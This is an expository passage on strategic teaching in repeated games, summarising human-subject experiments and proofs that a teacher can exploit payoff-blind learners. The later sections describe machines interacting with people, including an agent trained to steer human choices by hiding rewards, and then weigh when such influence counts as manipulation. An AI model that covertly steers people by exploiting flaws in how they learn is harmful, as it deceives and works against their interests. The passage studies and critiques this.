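In *Convergence*, Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012) looked for teachers among 64 students at New York University. Pairs played a game with three actions per player for 20 rounds, then changed partners and played a second game. Each game had only one pure-strategy equilibrium, and no other outcome was better for both players, so it was fairly clear what a teacher would teach. In every round, players also forecast how likely each of their partner's actions was, and earned more for accurate forecasts. The researchers took it as a sign of teaching when a player kept choosing her equilibrium action even though her own forecast made another action more profitable.

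Both players settled on the equilibrium in 17 of 32 pairs in the first game and 16 of 32 in the second. In the first game, the player who settled earlier did so in round 3.4 on average, about four rounds before her forecasts justified it. For the player who settled later, the gap was less than one round. The second game showed a similar pattern. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may be biased, because they used the round in which a player settled both to sort the players and to measure the gap.

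Their other measure provides stronger evidence in one game than in the other. When players departed from their best response in the first ten rounds, they chose the equilibrium action 62% of the time in the first game and 46% in the second. The researchers compare these figures with one third, the rate they expect from chance. But if the equilibrium action was never the best response in those rounds, players choosing at random between the two remaining actions would pick it half the time, so the 46% is weak evidence by itself.

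Teaching also occurred in pairs that never settled. In one, the row player chose her equilibrium action ten consecutive times, although her forecasts justified it only twice. Her partner tried the matching action three times but didn't stick to it, and she gave up. He would have earned 37% more if he had stuck to it after first trying it. Failed attempts lasted 5.6 rounds on average. In successful pairs where one player settled first, the other followed after about three rounds.

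Hyndman and colleagues attribute the failures to partners who changed their forecasts too slowly. They estimated how much weight each player gave to older rounds, where 0 means only the last round counts and 1 means all rounds count equally. Players who followed a partner to equilibrium averaged 0.56 and 0.62 in the two games, while players in pairs that failed averaged 0.85. The average for failed pairs includes the teachers as well as their students, so the comparison doesn't measure the students alone. Players in failed pairs chose the best response to their own forecasts at least as often as the others did, which suggests that failing to act on their forecasts was not the main problem.

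The researchers then made teaching harder, either by hiding the partner's payoffs or by changing partners every round. The table gives the share of equilibrium actions in rounds 11 to 20:

| | Same partner, both players' payoffs visible | Same partner, own payoffs only | New partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 64.5% | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| **Second game** | 55.3% | 17.9% | 7.0% |

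Models in which players consider only past moves don't predict these declines. But hiding the partner's payoffs removes more than the chance to teach, because it also makes it harder to work out what a sensible partner would do.

Players can also reach an equilibrium without a teacher. When players had new partners every round, the share of equilibrium play in the first game rose to 93% by the last ten of 60 rounds. That game had a dominated action, and once players stopped using it, other actions became unprofitable in turn until only the equilibrium remained. Actions could not be eliminated this way in the second game, where the share was still only 6%.

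Asking for forecasts may itself make people think more strategically. In 20 pairs who were not asked, 65% settled on the equilibrium in the first game but only 25% in the second. With so few pairs, neither difference from the main experiment was statistically significant.

### What people choose to teach

Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Learning and Sophistication*, varied how much a teacher could gain and what teaching cost. In their games, both players do better if both choose X than if both choose Y, but either outcome is an equilibrium. If the row player chooses X while her partner still chooses Y, she loses either 4 or 12 points compared with joining him at Y. Moving the pair from Y to X gains her either 28 or 8 points a round. The 2012 paper reports these results after 20 rounds:

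| Row player's gain per round | Her cost per round of teaching | Pairs that settled on X | Pairs that settled on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| 28 | 12 | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 4 | 42.1% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 12 | 26.7% | 40.0% |

A teacher who gives up on a slow student may be acting sensibly, because the game may end before she recovers her losses. The column player does better by choosing X only if he thinks his partner is at least 80% likely to choose it. Suppose she has played Y for five rounds and then switches to X. If he gives older rounds a weight of 0.56, three rounds of X convince him. At 0.85, he needs eight. With the high cost and the low gain, she would lose 96 points over those eight rounds and need 12 more to recover them. Only seven rounds would be left. With the low cost and the high gain, she would recover her losses within two rounds.

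People also teach when they disagree about the lesson. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, used this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Y | Z | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Y** | 10, 20 | 44, 46 | 35, 40 |
| **Z** | 30, 60 | 40, 52 | 40, 52 |
| **X** | 22, 46 | 40, 52 | 40, 52 |

Each player wants to play Y while the other plays Z. If both insist on Y, they do very badly, with payoffs of 10 and 20. The equilibrium in which both play X is a compromise.

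Of the 17 fixed pairs in the analysis, only three had settled after 20 rounds, but nine had after 30. Five settled on the row player's favourite equilibrium, four on the column player's and none on the compromise. Terracol and Vaksmann found that the more tenacious teachers could get their favourite outcome at their opponents' expense. Hyndman and colleagues infer that people teach to raise their own payoffs rather than to be fair. The game is a poor test of fairness, however, because whatever the other player does, Z pays at least as much as X and sometimes more. Players therefore had a reason unrelated to teaching to avoid the compromise.

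Self-interest is easier to see in an experiment by Fehr, Kübler and Danz, which Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed. Six of 27 pairs settled on an outcome better for both players than the equilibrium. In all six, the column player switched to a more profitable action in the last round, when it could no longer influence future behaviour.

In other games, researchers have found little or no teaching between people. Terracol and Vaksmann describe experiments in which players act as competing firms and choose how much to produce. A firm might produce a lot in the hope that its rivals will cut back, but people tended to copy each other, and output stayed high. When people played against learning programs, they often taught the programs to produce less. The exception was a program that imitated its rivals, because such a program raises its output when a rival profits from high output.

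### Passing a routine on to new partners

Players can also teach a routine rather than a single action. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied turn-taking among 192 students in Hong Kong. Two players each choose between a good and a bad fishing spot and share the catch if they choose the same one. The bad spot is the dominated choice, but both players do best over time by taking turns at the good one. Each student played seven repeated games, each with a new partner, and each game had a 90% chance of continuing after every round.

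In both versions of the game, taking turns earned each player an average of 70 a round:

| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Both always choose the good spot** | 49 each | 60 each |
| **Cost of choosing the bad spot when the partner chooses the good one** | 7 | 40 |
| **Pairs that took turns, in games longer than four rounds** | 40% | 19% |

A teacher who gives way once in vain can make up the loss in one round of successful turn-taking when conflict is low, but needs four rounds when conflict is high.

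Experience with taking turns made a large difference. When neither partner had taken turns before, 20% of pairs did so in the low-conflict version and 7% in the high-conflict version. When one partner had, the rates were 28% and 24%. When both had, every pair took turns in both versions. Some of this difference may arise because people inclined to take turns are more likely to have done it before.

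Cason and colleagues identified the teacher as the player who started alternating first or, if both started together, the one who began with the bad spot. In 29 of the 42 turn-taking pairs with an identifiable teacher and exactly one experienced player, the experienced player was the teacher. Typically, one player gave way in the first round and the other returned the favour in the second. But in one pair, the teacher alternated for 11 rounds while her partner kept taking the good spot, and he began to take turns only after she seemed to have given up.

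These students taught their partners a choice that is dominated in a single round, as the teacher in the 1996 dilemma had to. Once the partners had learned it, they kept making that choice because they could see that giving way now would bring a better payoff in the next round. Among the 664 games, only nine pairs began taking turns and then stopped.

### When a teacher can mislead a learner

Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, asks whether it is wise to follow a learning rule that ignores the other player's payoffs. Economists call such a rule uncoupled. His example uses two games that differ only in the row player's payoffs. This is the second:

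| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **b** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **c** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

The row player does better with b whatever her partner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play b, which gives them 13 each. In the first game, c gives her 17 and 14 instead, which makes c her dominant action. In that game's equilibrium, she plays c and her partner plays a.

If her partner's rule ignores her payoffs, he can't tell the two games apart. She can play the second game as if it were the first, and a rule that finds the equilibrium in every such game will lead him to a. She then gets 15 instead of 13, while he gets 7 instead of 13.

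Schipper proves that a teacher who knows her partner's payoffs can exploit any uncoupled rule that reaches equilibrium in all two-player games with a pure-strategy equilibrium. Averaged over those games, she can guarantee at least her Stackelberg value, which is more than she would earn by following such a rule herself. A player therefore has a reason to abandon the rule and teach if others use it.

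The exceptions are games that Schipper calls "strategically trivial." In some, each player can find an equilibrium action just by ruling out dominated ones. In others, one outcome is best for both players, so neither gains by misleading a partner who will reach it anyway.

The teacher may not need to know her partner's payoffs in advance. If he learns from only a fixed number of recent rounds, she can let play settle, work out his best responses, and then start teaching. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that no-regret learners can hide their payoffs, because a student with a short memory soon forgets the rounds she spent working out his responses.

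A person who can see both players' payoffs has more options. In the example, he could notice that c is a poor choice for her and suspect that she is trying to influence him. But while she keeps playing c, a is still his best response. To resist, he would have to play b, losing 1 point a round while she loses 6, and hope that she gives in first.

### Machines that play with people

A machine that teaches people has to work quickly, since people won't play thousands of rounds. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) began by comparing 25 algorithms in two-player games of 100 to 50,000 rounds, ranking the algorithms on six measures, such as average payoff and worst result. An algorithm called S++ came first or second on every measure. Bully also ranked near the top overall, well ahead of Godfather, which did well in the prisoner's dilemma but not consistently in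 other games.

S++ chooses among a set of strategies, some that lead and some that follow. It keeps a target for its average payoff and considers only strategies that might meet that target. When two copies play chicken, each first tries to force the other to yield, and both switch to cooperating when that fails.

S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, people and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People also failed to cooperate consistently with each other, so the algorithm was not the only cause.

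Crandall and colleagues then let players send messages from a fixed list at the start of each round. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they don't change the payoffs and aren't binding. A new version of the algorithm, S#, announced the aim of its current strategy and used its partner's proposals to help choose the next one. In a final study with 66 participants and three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both in pairs of people and in pairs of one person and S#. Without messages, when S# is the same algorithm as S++, neither kind of pair cooperated often.

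*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reports that, without talk, the algorithm S# cooperates much more with similar machines than with people. This is evidence against relying on moves alone with people, at least for this algorithm. Without an explanation, a person can mistake a punishment for greed or a generous move for an error. The paper also studies a game with several ways to cooperate. Some are fair and fairly safe but inefficient, while another is fair and efficient but riskier. A partner who sees only moves has to work out which of these the machine is offering.

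Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained neural networks to imitate people's recorded choices, trained other agents to steer these simulated people, and then tested the agents on real people. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the agent decided which choices would bring a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to each option, yet people chose the option it was steering them toward about 70% of the time. The agent could achieve this by placing the other option's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose it.

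That agent had more power than an embedded teacher, because it controlled the rewards directly. In another of their tasks, a trust game, the agent could influence a human investor only by choosing how much money to return. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train one version to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two players' earnings equal.

### When shaping a person is manipulation

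People often call such influence manipulation because the person being influenced doesn't know about it, because it serves a goal that isn't theirs, or because they would object if told. The usual reply is that incentives and reciprocity always shape behaviour. People return favours and stop helping those who cheat them, usually without announcing that they are teaching anyone.

The turn-taking experiment supports this reply. The teachers there could not explain what they were doing, but their partners gained from the lesson, so unannounced influence is not always manipulation. Influence that benefits the teacher at the student's expense is not always manipulation either. Terracol and Vaksmann's players could see their opponents' actions and earnings, and those who gave way were outlasted without being deceived.

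A more useful test is whether the lesson would still work if the student knew exactly what the teacher was doing. Turn-taking would probably start sooner, and tit-for-tat would still give a patient player a reason to cooperate. The blind Q-learner's cooperation would fail this test because it depends on a false estimate. The lesson in Dezfouli and colleagues' first task would also fail, at least for a person who wanted rewards. Both options offered rewards equally often, but the agent led people to favour one by hiding the other's rewards.

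By this standard, the reply about incentives and reciprocity justifies lessons that give a person a real reason to change, but not lessons that work only because of a flaw in how the person learns. The reply also depends on the two sides being roughly equal. In Hyndman and colleagues' experiment, failed teachers usually gave up after a few rounds, but a program can practise on simulated people for millions of rounds and needn't stop punishing a real person after a few.

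But the person's objection can't settle the matter by itself. A driver who bullies a self-driving car may well object to being blocked in return, even if he knows exactly why the car does it. He would be objecting to the penalty, which other road users might consider fair, rather than to any deception.

People can also understand the lesson without knowing who is teaching it. Crandall and colleagues' interface hid whether the partner was a person or a machine, and many participants couldn't tell. S# openly proposed cooperation that benefited both sides, but a participant could welcome the result and still object to having mistaken a machine for a person. A designer can address both concerns by telling people that they are playing with a machine and how it will respond to their moves, as Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed for punishing agents. She then has to test the lesson again, since people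 who know this may respond differently.
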